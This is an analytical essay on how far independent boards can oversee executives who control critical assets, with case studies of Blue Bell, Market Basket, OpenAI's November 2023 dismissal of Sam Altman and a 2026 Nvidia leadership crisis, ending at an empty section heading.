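# Whether Independent Boards Can Check Executives Who Control a Critical Asset

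## What a board needs in order to check an executive

A board of directors has legal authority over a company or similar organisation, including the power to appoint and dismiss its chief executive. Directors usually meet several times a year. The executives run the business between meetings, and the board's task is to guide them, monitor them and, if necessary, replace them.

Checking an executive becomes harder, and matters more to outsiders, when the organisation holds a critical asset. A critical asset is something that few possess, many depend on, and can do serious harm if its holders misuse or mismanage it. Examples are nuclear power stations, the supply of advanced chips, and frontier AI models (the most capable models at a given time). An organisation that controls access to such an asset is a custodian. A custodian's board is one of several oversight bodies that may watch it from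 outside its management. The others include regulators, inspectorates and legislative committees, which have different powers but often the same difficulty finding out what the executives know.

### What the law gives a board

Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, so its rules are a common starting point. The state's *General Corporation Law* provides that a corporation's business "shall be managed by or under the direction of a board of directors". Shareholders elect the directors, and the holders of a majority of the shares can normally remove them with or without cause. If directors sit in classes whose terms end in different years, shareholders can remove them only for cause, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. A charter can also reserve the election of particular directors to the holders of one class of stock, so the people who choose the board may not have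 put in most of the money. Corporations without stock, a form that many non-profits use, have members instead of shareholders.

Open Casebook, a collection of free legal textbooks, describes shareholders' oversight rights as weakened because the board has the authority to manage the company. Some major transactions need shareholders' consent as well as the board's approval, according to *The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's official guide to its company law.

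The board in turn leaves daily management to the executives and keeps the larger decisions. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, recommends in its principles of corporate governance that boards approve strategy, budgets and big acquisitions, oversee risk, set executives' pay, and select and replace the chief executive. Some countries divide the work between a supervisory board with no executives and a management board of executives. Boards can also investigate. In Delaware a board may give a committee of directors most of its powers, and the committee can hire outside lawyers to question staff and read files.

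Unless the charter or bylaws require more, a majority of directors makes a quorum and a majority of those present can carry a motion. On a board of nine, three votes are therefore enough if only five directors attend. Directors can act without a meeting only if all of them consent. A chief executive who sits on the board can withhold consent, so colleagues who want to dismiss him must hold a meeting.

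Many of these checks rely on independent directors, meaning board members who are not executives and have no material tie to the company under whichever rule applies. The New York Stock Exchange's *Listed Company Manual* requires a majority of them, except at companies where one person or group holds more than half of the votes. A director is not independent if he or she worked for the company in the last three years, or received more than $120,000 from it in any twelve months of that period, apart from directors' fees and pensions. Ties to the auditor or to firms that do a lot of business with the company can also disqualify a director. The board must also find that the director has no material relationship with the company, so directors in effect certify one another.

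These tests concern employment and money. The exchange requires members of a board's audit committee to be financially literate, but it doesn't require directors who oversee a reactor or an AI model to understand the technology.

### Seeing, judging, acting and holding

To check an executive, a board must see what is happening, judge it correctly, vote to act, and make its decision hold. If any of these steps fails, the executive stays in control, whatever the bylaws provide. Each of these failures has happened at ordinary companies.

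Boards have difficulty seeing what executives are doing because executives nearly always know more about the business than their overseers do, a gap economists call information asymmetry. The OECD acknowledges that non-executive directors typically lack the access to information that managers have. It recommends putting these directors in touch with people such as the internal auditor and the head of risk, and letting them take independent advice at the company's expense.

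Blue Bell, an American ice-cream maker, shows what can happen without such channels. A listeria outbreak killed three customers and led to a full recall, months of closed plants and a rescue financing that heavily diluted existing shareholders, according to the legal publisher Mondaq. A shareholder sued the directors, and a lower court dismissed the claim. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that dismissal in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019). The complaint alleged that the board had no food-safety committee and no procedure for regular food-safety reports, and that its minutes contained no discussion of repeated positive tests for listeria, according to a case summary by Midpage, a legal research service. These allegations had not been proven at trial, and the court took them as true only to decide whether the case could proceed.

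The legal duty that follows from the case is modest. Directors must make a good-faith effort to inform themselves about a compliance issue "intrinsically critical to the company's business operation", a phrase from the judgment quoted in Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019). A board with a reporting system that works badly faces much less legal risk than a board with none. Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's own officers. Neither rule gives directors direct technical access, meaning the ability to inspect or test the asset, and read its records, without going through management. At Blue Bell, such access would have let directors read the test results themselves or send their own samples to a laboratory.

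Overseers can have all the relevant information and still be unable to judge it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gives the example of outside examiners of a doctoral thesis who take no interest in it until they receive the finished text. By then they usually have to accept it. Company directors who take no interest in the annual report until it is presented to them are in the same position.

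Blue Bell also shows how hard it can be for a board to vote to act. Before a Delaware court lets a shareholder sue on a company's behalf, it asks whether the board could decide impartially about bringing the suit itself. One director, W.J. Rankin, had spent decades at Blue Bell and owed his rise there to the chief executive's family. A community fundraising campaign had also led to a building being named after him. The Supreme Court held that these facts raised a reasonable doubt about his independence. The stock exchange's fixed tests measure money and recent employment, which would be a poor guide to this kind of loyalty. When such loyalties lead an overseer to serve the interests of those it oversees, it is called capture. Capture does not require a bribe, and it can affect a regulator as easily as a board.

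The board of Market Basket, a New England supermarket chain, failed at the last step, making a decision hold. In 2014 the board, then controlled by Arthur S. Demoulas, dismissed his cousin Arthur T. Demoulas as chief executive. Employees protested and shelves went bare until Arthur T. and his sisters bought the chain for $1.6 billion, as Retail Brew (2025) reports. The work stoppage and a customer boycott lasted for weeks, according to GBH News (2025), and Arthur T. returned under the new ownership.

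A later board prepared more carefully before dismissing Demoulas again. It suspended him in May 2025, waited for a law firm's investigation, tried mediation without success and fired him in September, with the chief financial officer as interim head. Valley News (2026) reports that the board then went to court in Delaware to back up its decision. The company and three of its directors were the plaintiffs in the resulting Court of Chancery case, *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas* (2026). CBS News reports that the judge accepted that the directors had good-faith reasons to fear a second walkout and that Demoulas had met their requests for financial information with a "passive-aggressive stance". Two Market Basket executives told GBH News that they had never heard Demoulas mention a stoppage.

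By the April 2026 ruling, the second dismissal had stood for seven months. The preparation probably helped, but so did a change in his support. According to the judge, he now refused to compromise with the sisters who had joined him in buying the company in 2014.

### Formal and real authority

In 2014, the Market Basket board had the right to dismiss its chief executive but could not control the walkouts that followed. Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. They explain the gap between the two by differences in information, so their theory applies more to a board's ability to see and judge what an executive does than to walkouts.

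In their model a principal (a board, for instance) and an agent (its management) look for a project to carry out. The board learns enough to choose for itself with probability *E*, and the executive with probability *e*. An informed board picks the project it likes best, which is worth *B* to it. If only the executive is informed, he proposes his own favourite. The board accepts, because his favourite is still worth something to it on average, namely a fraction *α* of *B*. Becoming informed costs the board time and effort, written *g(E)*. Its expected payoff is then:

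*E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)*

Suppose the board is informed one time in ten and the executive nine times in ten. The board makes its own choice in 10% of cases. In 81%, only the executive is informed, and the board endorses his choice. In the remaining 9%, neither knows enough and nothing happens. The board could lawfully overrule him every time, but in the 81% its approval is a formality and he has the real authority.

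Boards can monitor too closely. An executive who expects the board to overrule him has less reason to search for good projects, so Aghion and Tirole find that a principal can gain from staying partly ignorant. This is a serious argument against intrusive boards, but it applies to choices whose merits nobody knows beforehand. Where both sides know in advance which conduct is wrong, as with embezzlement, closer monitoring makes the agent behave better. The merits of a custodian's research programme are uncertain in advance. Using the asset for private gain is much nearer to embezzlement, so watching for it should do little to discourage the custodian's initiative.

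The executive also chooses how much to tell the board. If the board becomes informed, it picks the option it prefers, which gives him only a fraction *β* of the benefit he would get from his own favourite. If the board stays uninformed, he gets the full benefit whenever he is informed himself, which happens with probability *e*. He therefore gains from helping the board learn only if *β* is greater than *e*. The better he understands the asset, the more closely his interests must match the board's for him to gain by sharing what he knows. For example, an executive who is informed nine times in ten would share it only if the board's choice gave him more than nine-tenths of the benefit of his own.

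Deadlines also help the executive. In the model, an overseer with little time to decide does best to look briefly at the proposal and then approve it. Aghion and Tirole suggest, without working it out formally, that a late proposal may arouse suspicion and so get more attention.

The rubber stamp depends on the executive's proposal being, on average, better for the board than doing nothing, an assumption that may not hold for dangerous assets. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a case in which one of the possible projects would harm the principal. An uninformed principal can then use her formal authority to withhold approval until the agent produces evidence that rules out the harmful project. A board can insist on this without being expert in the subject, as long as it, or someone it trusts, can verify the evidence.

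### Why custody makes oversight harder

Suppose a laboratory has built an AI system that designs drugs and materials far better than any other group can, and only the laboratory's director and a few deputies may query it. The board receives quarterly accounts, a list of publications and a safety report that the deputies write. The director could ask the system which companies' experimental drugs are likely to fail in trials, and a relative could trade on the answer. He could also ask it how to make a toxic compound. Either request would use a few minutes of computing time from a budget the board had already approved.

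Misuse of this kind may not show up in sales or accounts. Blue Bell's problems produced test results at its plants and, eventually, sick customers. Market Basket's directors knew which financial information they wanted and could tell that they were not getting it. But the laboratory's directors may not know there is anything to ask for, and the people whose conduct the query log records control that log, if one exists. For direct technical access, the board would need at least a copy of the log that management cannot edit and an engineer who reports to the board.

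Someone must still interpret the log. Telling whether a series of questions about a protein belongs to vaccine research or to something worse takes rare expertise, and most of the people who have it may work for the laboratory or hope to. The usual remedy is outside advice at the company's expense, but this requires outsiders who have experience with the asset. If nobody else has a comparable system, a consultant may know little more about it than the board does, and secrecy rules can keep even a good consultant from seeing the details. In the terms of the model, *e* is close to one and *E* is close to zero, so the director holds nearly all the real authority.

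Exclusive use also allows favours that independence rules were not written to catch. A director of the laboratory might run a rare-disease charity and receive a promising list of compounds for free. The stock exchange's $120,000 test would miss this gift because it counts direct compensation. A conscientious board could treat the gift as a material relationship only if it knew about it.

After a dismissal, the people who understand the asset can leave, and a rival or an investor may be glad to take them in. Market Basket could not withstand a few weeks without its staff, even though new workers can learn to stock shelves. The laboratory's board might keep the buildings, the computers and the legal title to the system but have nobody able to run it safely. Executives know this, and so do directors before they vote. In November 2023, a threat of mass departure helped to undo OpenAI's dismissal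 of its chief executive within five days. However, researchers who leave keep their knowledge but lose the use of the system itself, provided that the board controls the passwords and the machines on the day they go.

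## OpenAI, November 2023: a dismissal reversed in five days

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Tuesday it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were set to leave the board. A law firm that later reviewed the episode concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, so the case is useful for studying what can defeat a board with a strong legal position. It is also better documented than most boardroom disputes, because several of the people involved testified under oath in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders.

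### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise capital, and the non-profit kept control. In the statement announcing Altman's dismissal, OpenAI (2023) said that the non-profit governed all of OpenAI's activities and that the board's independent directors held no equity. Microsoft, the largest investor, had promised roughly $13 billion and supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained and ran its models, but it had no seat on the board.

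On paper, few boards have been freer to dismiss a chief executive than OpenAI's. Shareholders in an ordinary Delaware company can vote the directors out, but OpenAI's board ran a charity, which has no shareholders, so nobody who had put money into OpenAI could do this. The outside directors also owned no shares, so they would not have lost money if the company's value fell.

The board had six members that November. Three were executives: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

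The board began 2023 with nine directors. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's company Neuralink, and Will Hurd, a former congressman, left that year, and the board did not replace them. Without their departures, the board probably would not have dismissed Altman. Sutskever testified for the Musk lawsuit in October 2025, and the forum LessWrong carries part of his testimony as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. He said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but it wasn't feasible until a run of departures because most directors had been "obviously friendly" with Altman.

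Even then, Sutskever and the three outsiders had no votes to spare. With all six directors present, a motion needed four votes under the usual majority rule. If an ally of Altman had held any one of their seats, the vote could have been tied, and a tied motion fails.

Altman was trying to remove Toner, one of the directors. In October 2023 she had co-written a paper arguing that the release of ChatGPT had pushed competitors to rush out their own products, perhaps at the expense of safeguards. Altman complained that the paper had harmed OpenAI and sought support for removing her, according to Inc.'s *OpenAI Ex-Board Member Speaks–Barely–About Altman Firing*. Sutskever remembered the paper as praising Anthropic, a rival laboratory, and thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director of OpenAI. He discussed her removal with Altman and at one point supported it. A few weeks later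 he and Toner both voted to dismiss Altman.

### What the directors say Altman kept from them

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media* reports Toner's testimony that the board heard about the launch from social media and not from management. She added that she was used to the board not being informed about things. Zilis, then a director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Zilis works for Neuralink and has four children with Musk, so she had reasons to favour his case, but her account agrees with Toner's. In Altman's defence, ChatGPT was a chat window on a model that OpenAI already offered to software developers, and hardly anyone expected it to become famous within weeks,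 so a chief executive could in good faith have thought it too minor to raise with the board.

Silence about the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies, is harder to excuse. In May 2024 Toner said in a podcast interview that Altman had not told the board he owned the fund, while he presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. Fox Business' *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was ousted last November* reports this account, which she did not give under oath. OpenAI says Altman held the fund temporarily, because that was the quickest way to set it up, and had no personal financial interest in it. Even so, the directors needed to know who legally owned it. The New York Stock Exchange's rules, which did not apply to OpenAI, do not allow a sitting chief executive to count as independent.

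Toner's most serious complaint in the same interview was that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not tell how well these worked. The most specific sworn evidence of this kind comes from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. OpenAI had an internal safety board that was supposed to review new models before release. Murati testified that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared one model to skip the review. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she said no when asked whether he was telling the truth.

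Sutskever had written to the directors about what appears to be the same incident. His account concerned GPT-4 Turbo, an enhanced version of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him, he admitted that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review, or whether Altman had been for or against it. He had heard about the matter only from Murati.

This testimony supports less than Toner's complaint does, because Altman allegedly misled Murati, one of his own executives, which does not show that he told the directors the same thing. With direct technical access, the directors could have checked the safety board's records to see whether GPT-4 Turbo had passed.

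At the trial, Musk's lawyers claimed that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. David Schizer, an expert witness on non-profits, testified that a board could not accept such conduct, according to Piedmont Exedra. His testimony assumed that the lawyers' claims were true.

Toner testified that no single incident led to the dismissal. She described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight (Fortune, 2026). In another recorded testimony, a former director who had voted for the dismissal referred to a "toxic culture of lying" (Atkins, 2026).

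Altman rejects these accounts. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson", he told the court, according to DW. Asked again whether he had misled people in business, he said he did not think so. Musk's lawyer then said that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all testified that Altman had lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman replied that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree, The Mendocino Voice reports.

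On a call after the dismissal, the directors pressed Altman to acknowledge a pattern of deception, according to a *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that the AI blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. People on the call say he answered that he could not change his personality. Altman doesn't recall saying this but doesn't deny it.

### How the evidence reached the board

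Toner described the chief executive as the board's "main conduit to the company". Sutskever became another in the autumn of 2023, when he told the outside directors of his concerns. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever then wrote a 52-page memo, accusing Altman on the first page of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever also wrote a critical memo about Brockman.

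Sutskever sent the memo on Altman only to the three outside directors, in a disappearing email. He testified that if Altman had known of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever was also worried about leaks. Toner has said that employees were scared to go against Altman and that some had suffered retaliation for criticising him. One section of the memo alleged that Altman had subtly retaliated against Murati for her feedback. Altman's attempt to get Toner off the board gave the directors another reason for secrecy, since they might have lost their majority within another month.

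Secrecy made it hard to check the evidence. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked Sutskever how he knew various things in the memo. He had claimed in it that Altman lost an earlier job, as head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, but he had not asked Lightcap about it. He also had not spoken to the lawyer whose advice Altman had allegedly misreported, or to a colleague who had sat in on meetings between Altman and Murati. He said that checking had not occurred to him because he fully believed Murati. In the memo he suggested people for the directors to talk to, but he did not know whether they had done so.

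In the same testimony, Sutskever called the process "rushed" and attributed this to the board's inexperience. He said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is, and that second-hand knowledge should prompt further investigation. The directors no longer had to rely on Altman's account of what was happening at OpenAI, but much of the memo relied on Murati's word.

A formal inquiry might have fixed this, but starting one while Altman ran the company and Brockman chaired the board would have been risky. Investigators would have had to interview staff, and somebody would have told Altman. Market Basket's directors avoided this problem in 2025 by suspending their chief executive first and having a law firm investigate while he was away. OpenAI's directors could have tried that too, though suspending Altman might have set off the same revolt as firing him did.

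All the main witnesses had interests at stake. Murati now runs a competing laboratory that has hired many people from OpenAI. Sutskever also founded a competitor, but when he testified he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his lawyers. Those ties to OpenAI give some extra weight to the parts of his testimony that hurt Altman.

### From Friday to Tuesday

In its statement of 17 November, the board said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this made it harder for the directors to do their job. They gave no example. They named Murati interim chief executive and said they expected a "seamless transition". Brockman, who was to lose the chair but keep his job, quit in protest, according to Fortune (2023). Altman flew home to San Francisco and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile", according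 to the *New Yorker* account that thezvi quotes. He said that, judging by his phone records, he spent over half of each day on calls.

The executives soon met the directors and told them that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would go against its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner answered that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Her answer was defensible in principle, because the charity's purpose was to benefit humanity, not to keep a company alive. Sutskever could imagine agreeing with her in extreme circumstances, but he was sure that this was not such a case. For employees, her answer meant that a director was prepared to see their jobs and shares disappear.

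Over that weekend the directors also considered merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever did not know which side had made the first approach, but he remembered a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, the siblings who had left OpenAI to found Anthropic. He was very unhappy about the idea. The other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all, as he recalled. Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended almost immediately. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* gives only his side. If he is right, the directors had realized within two days that they needed people who could run a frontier laboratory, and that very few such people worked outside OpenAI.

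Murati had already turned against the dismissal. She moved to rehire Altman, and on Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video-streaming site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. According to Financial Express' *‘My concern with Sam was…’*, Murati testified that the company had faced a "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that she had stayed in close contact with Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft. She also said that Google's DeepMind and Musk's companies were trying to recruit OpenAI's staff.

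Toner has described Murati as watching to see which way the wind was blowing without realising that she decided it, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. The judgement is harsh, but Murati's support mattered a great deal because she had supplied much of the evidence and, for two days, held the office from which she could have defended the decision.

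On Monday 20 November, Microsoft announced a new AI research team led by Altman. The same day, most of OpenAI's employees signed a letter telling the board to resign and reinstate Altman and Brockman. If it refused, they would follow Altman to Microsoft. 凤凰网科技 puts the final count at more than 700 signatures from about 770 employees. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal, according to Fortune (2023). He later testified that he had signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed, and that he had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way" about Altman's removal.

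The employees also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion. Altman's removal put that sale in doubt. It is impossible to say how many employees signed the letter for this reason, how many out of loyalty to Altman, and how many because everyone around them was signing.

With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four directors. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still formed a majority after Sutskever changed his mind. They agreed to give way on Tuesday 21 November, although no vote had gone against them and no court or shareholder had overruled them.

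Under the agreement, Altman returned as chief executive, and McCauley, Toner and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed on a three-member board with Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. The departing directors gained something, since Altman and Brockman did not immediately regain their board seats and the new board commissioned an independent review of what had happened.

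### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers formed the committee that oversaw the review. They interviewed several law firms and chose WilmerHale, according to an update to OpenAI's *Sam Altman returns as CEO* (2023). Both men got their board seats through the agreement that brought Altman back, and a finding that he should be removed would have undone that agreement. There is no evidence that this influenced them, and Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence.

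WilmerHale conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI released a summary in March 2024, but the lawyers' own report is not public. According to the summary, a breakdown of trust between Altman and the earlier board led to the dismissal. The lawyers considered the statement of 17 November an accurate account of the board's decision and reasons. They also found that the directors had acted quickly, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns. The directors had expected the dismissal to ease problems among the managers and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

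The summary's main conclusion is that the board "acted within its broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". These findings are compatible because a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even if another board could reasonably have kept him. The new directors expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and Altman rejoined the board.

According to the same summary, concerns about product safety or the pace of development did not lead to the decision. Shear had said much the same on the Monday of the crisis. Toner's complaint is compatible with this because it was about whether Altman told the truth about safety procedures, and a director can distrust an executive's reports about a model without believing that the model is dangerous.

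OpenAI also announced an anonymous employee hotline, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and additional board committees. It later added a committee with power over releases. A hotline might have given the earlier board witnesses besides Sutskever and Murati.

Toner has defended the vote. In her first interview after leaving the board, she told *The Wall Street Journal* that the vote was meant to strengthen OpenAI and help it achieve its mission, according to Inc., but she declined to say whether she would have done anything differently. She later told the Swiss broadcaster SRF that the directors had not received the information they needed to do their job, and that the job was impossible without trust in the chief executive (*Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*).

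### What the Musk trial decided

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying the non-profit's mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). He wanted tens of billions of dollars in damages and a reversal of the for-profit conversion OpenAI had completed in October 2025. He also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. OpenAI replied that he was trying to undermine a competitor to his own AI company, xAI.

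After three weeks of testimony in Oakland, California, nine jurors took about two hours on 18 May 2026 to reject Musk's claims because he had waited too long to sue. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the case, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding on the deadline, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The time limit was three years, and the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its non-profit structure, according to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. The case is now heading to appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman fight heads to appeal with core claims untested*.

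The court therefore decided nothing about the dismissal. Lawyers used the events of November 2023 as evidence about Altman and OpenAI, and the jurors never had to say whether the board was right or which witnesses they believed. The testimony is still better evidence than the earlier interviews and leaks, because the witnesses risked prosecution for perjury and faced lawyers from both sides. Sutskever described his accusations against Altman when Musk's lawyer questioned him, and acknowledged to OpenAI's lawyer that he had checked few of them.

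### Information, explanation or power

The board's lack of information explains Altman's dismissal much better than its reversal. The directors had certainly lacked information for a long time. If Toner is right, they had not known about a product launch or the ownership of a fund, and could not tell how well the safety reviews were working. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Altman had most of the real authority because he was informed and they were not. But Murati and Sutskever knew the evidence better than any of the outside directors, and both signed the letter for Altman's return. More information of the same kind would hardly have saved the board's decision if the people who supplied that information no longer supported the dismissal.

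Another explanation is that the directors knew enough but explained themselves badly. They published one sentence of reasons and gave employees no example to weigh against their own experience of Altman. Murati testified that the board had not followed a process people could trust and that its handling of the dismissal caused "complete and utter chaos". A fuller account, or a few days' notice to Microsoft, might have reduced the number of signatures.

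The directors would have found it hard to give a fuller account, however. A pattern of behaviour is difficult to convey in a press statement because each incident looks small by itself. Much of the evidence also came from Murati, so publishing it would have exposed their new interim chief executive as a source. Nor had the directors checked the evidence well enough to defend it in public, and a good explanation would have required the inquiry they skipped. Even a good explanation would not have removed the financial reasons for wanting Altman back.

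The board's lack of power over staff, capital and computing best explains the events. Employees could threaten to leave because Microsoft had offered them jobs. They could have expected to continue much of their work there, since Microsoft owned the computers and had a licence to OpenAI's existing technology. The directors controlled the company that held the models but had nobody to run it, and their one attempt to find a replacement team, at Anthropic, failed.

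It is unclear how many people would have left. Signing a letter is easy when nine in ten colleagues have signed it, and Microsoft would have needed time to absorb 700 people. Nadella was still saying the partnership with OpenAI was solid. If the board had held out another two weeks, some of the signatories might have stayed. But the directors could not find out without risking the whole organisation, and by Monday even Sutskever thought the risk was real.

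The check failed at the last of the four steps, which was to make the decision hold. The directors saw a problem, though late and through two insiders. They judged it on evidence they had barely tested, and reached a conclusion that WilmerHale considered within their discretion. They acted with four votes out of six, a majority they had only because three seats were empty. The weaknesses in the earlier steps made the decision harder to defend, because the directors had no findings of their own to set against the letter. Even with a complete investigation, they would still have needed enough of the staff to keep working for them, on computers that belonged to Microsoft.

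## Nvidia, November 2026: a resignation reversed in eleven days

Nvidia designs the processors that most AI developers use to train and run their models. On 12 November 2026 it announced that Jensen Huang, its co-founder and only chief executive, had resigned after reports of a relationship with an executive at one of its customers. Five days later the board said it did not intend to take him back. On 23 November it announced that it had reinstated him, after the president of the United States had urged it to.

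Nvidia is a custodian because many organisations need its chips and few can make anything comparable. Its control is incomplete, since rivals such as AMD also sell AI chips, but CNA's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid deepening scandal* calls Nvidia's chips the oil of the AI boom and a strategic prize in the rivalry between the United States and China. Governments decide where Nvidia may sell them. In 2025 the Trump administration lifted limits on exports to many countries and announced a deal to let Nvidia and AMD sell in China in return for 15% of the sales, according to AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans as Debate over Intensifying AI Race* (2025). The board and the American government therefore both oversaw Nvidia, and in November 2026 the government pressured the board.

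### The directors

On paper, the board was well placed to remove Huang. He owned about 3.6% of the company and had no voting control (Raj, 2026, *Nvidia has no clear successor to Jensen Huang. Who could take over?*). Unlike OpenAI's directors in 2023, who answered to no shareholders, Nvidia's directors stand for election every year, and holders of 15% of the shares can call a special meeting. These rights protect shareholders from a lazy board, but they also give directors a personal reason to worry about the share price.

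Ten directors remained after Huang resigned. They had served for an average of almost 15 years, based on the start dates in Nvidia's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026), which it sends to shareholders before the annual meeting. Tench Coxe, Harvey Jones and Mark Stevens joined in 1993, the year Huang founded the company, although Stevens was off the board from 2006 to 2008. Coxe and Stevens were venture capitalists who had invested early. Jones had been chief executive of Synopsys, a software company that sold to Nvidia, and Brooke Seawell, another long-serving director, had been its chief financial officer. Stephen Neal, the lead independent director, is chairman emeritus of Nvidia's longtime law firm.

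All ten directors counted as independent under Nasdaq rules. Business Standard's *Nvidia board faces scrutiny after reversing decision to reinstate Huang* quotes Nada Kakabadse of Henley Business School, who thinks directors stop being independent after about eight years. Her limit would disqualify half of this board, but it is one professor's rule of thumb, and studies of many companies are a better guide to the effects of long service. The newer directors, who came from companies such as Taco Bell, Eli Lilly and Goldman Sachs, had looser ties to Huang.

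None of the ten directors had an evident background in national security. The proxy statement lists eight kinds of experience that the board wants in its members, including marketing but not national security. The committee that recruits directors also handled oversight of export rules, and it met three times in the year to January 2026. Nvidia had no chief compliance officer and, until that November, no board chair. Huang chose which senior managers would brief the board on important projects, although directors could also approach managers about risks and hire advisers without his consent. After their latest self-assessment, the directors had decided to concentrate on geopolitical risk and on developing managers, among other subjects.

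### From investigation to reinstatement

The customer was Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. American officials suspect that the executive, who left the company in 2025, had links to Chinese intelligence. The Justice Department is investigating whether Megaspeed broke the law. Nobody has proved either allegation. Singapore's home ministry said its authorities had not investigated her for espionage, according to IBTimes UK's *'The Exact Tick-Tock'* (2026), and Megaspeed says its business is lawful. The undisputed facts were serious enough for a board, because the chief executive had a relationship with an executive at a large customer, and Nvidia had to check whether that customer was obeying export rules.

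The directors were slow to act when the first reports appeared in late October. Outlook India's *Jensen Huang Resigns As Nvidia CEO After Affair Allegations And Board Probe* cites Bloomberg reporting that Huang had denied the relationship in internal questioning dating back to late 2025. On 6 November the *Financial Times* published a fuller account. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then confronted Huang, who admitted the relationship, and Teter told hesitant directors that they had to do something. As at OpenAI, the board depended on a senior insider to prompt it to act.

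On 8 November the board announced an independent investigation into reports that a foreign intelligence service had targeted Huang, and expressed confidence in him. Two days later the independent directors hired outside lawyers. On 11 November newspapers reported a second relationship, with an Nvidia executive, and the directors met to consider removing him, according to CNA, which cites a person familiar with the matter. He resigned that day, and the company announced his resignation on 12 November. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive and Jones became chair. Neither the press release nor the regulatory filing gave a reason, according to The Vanguard USA's *Jensen Huang Resigns as Nvidia CEO; Colette Kress Is Interim* (2026).

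On a call about the quarterly results on 17 November, Jones said that Huang had "voluntarily resigned" after disclosing personal behaviour inconsistent with the company's code of conduct. NPR's *Nvidia board says it does not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that the directors had accepted the resignation unanimously and did not intend to reinstate him. Earlier that day, Huang had said he would be honoured to return.

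Huang resigned rather than being dismissed. An executive who expects to lose a vote may prefer to leave first, so he may have left "voluntarily" only in form. The form still mattered, because the directors had published no findings against him that they would have to explain away when they changed their minds.

### The market and the president

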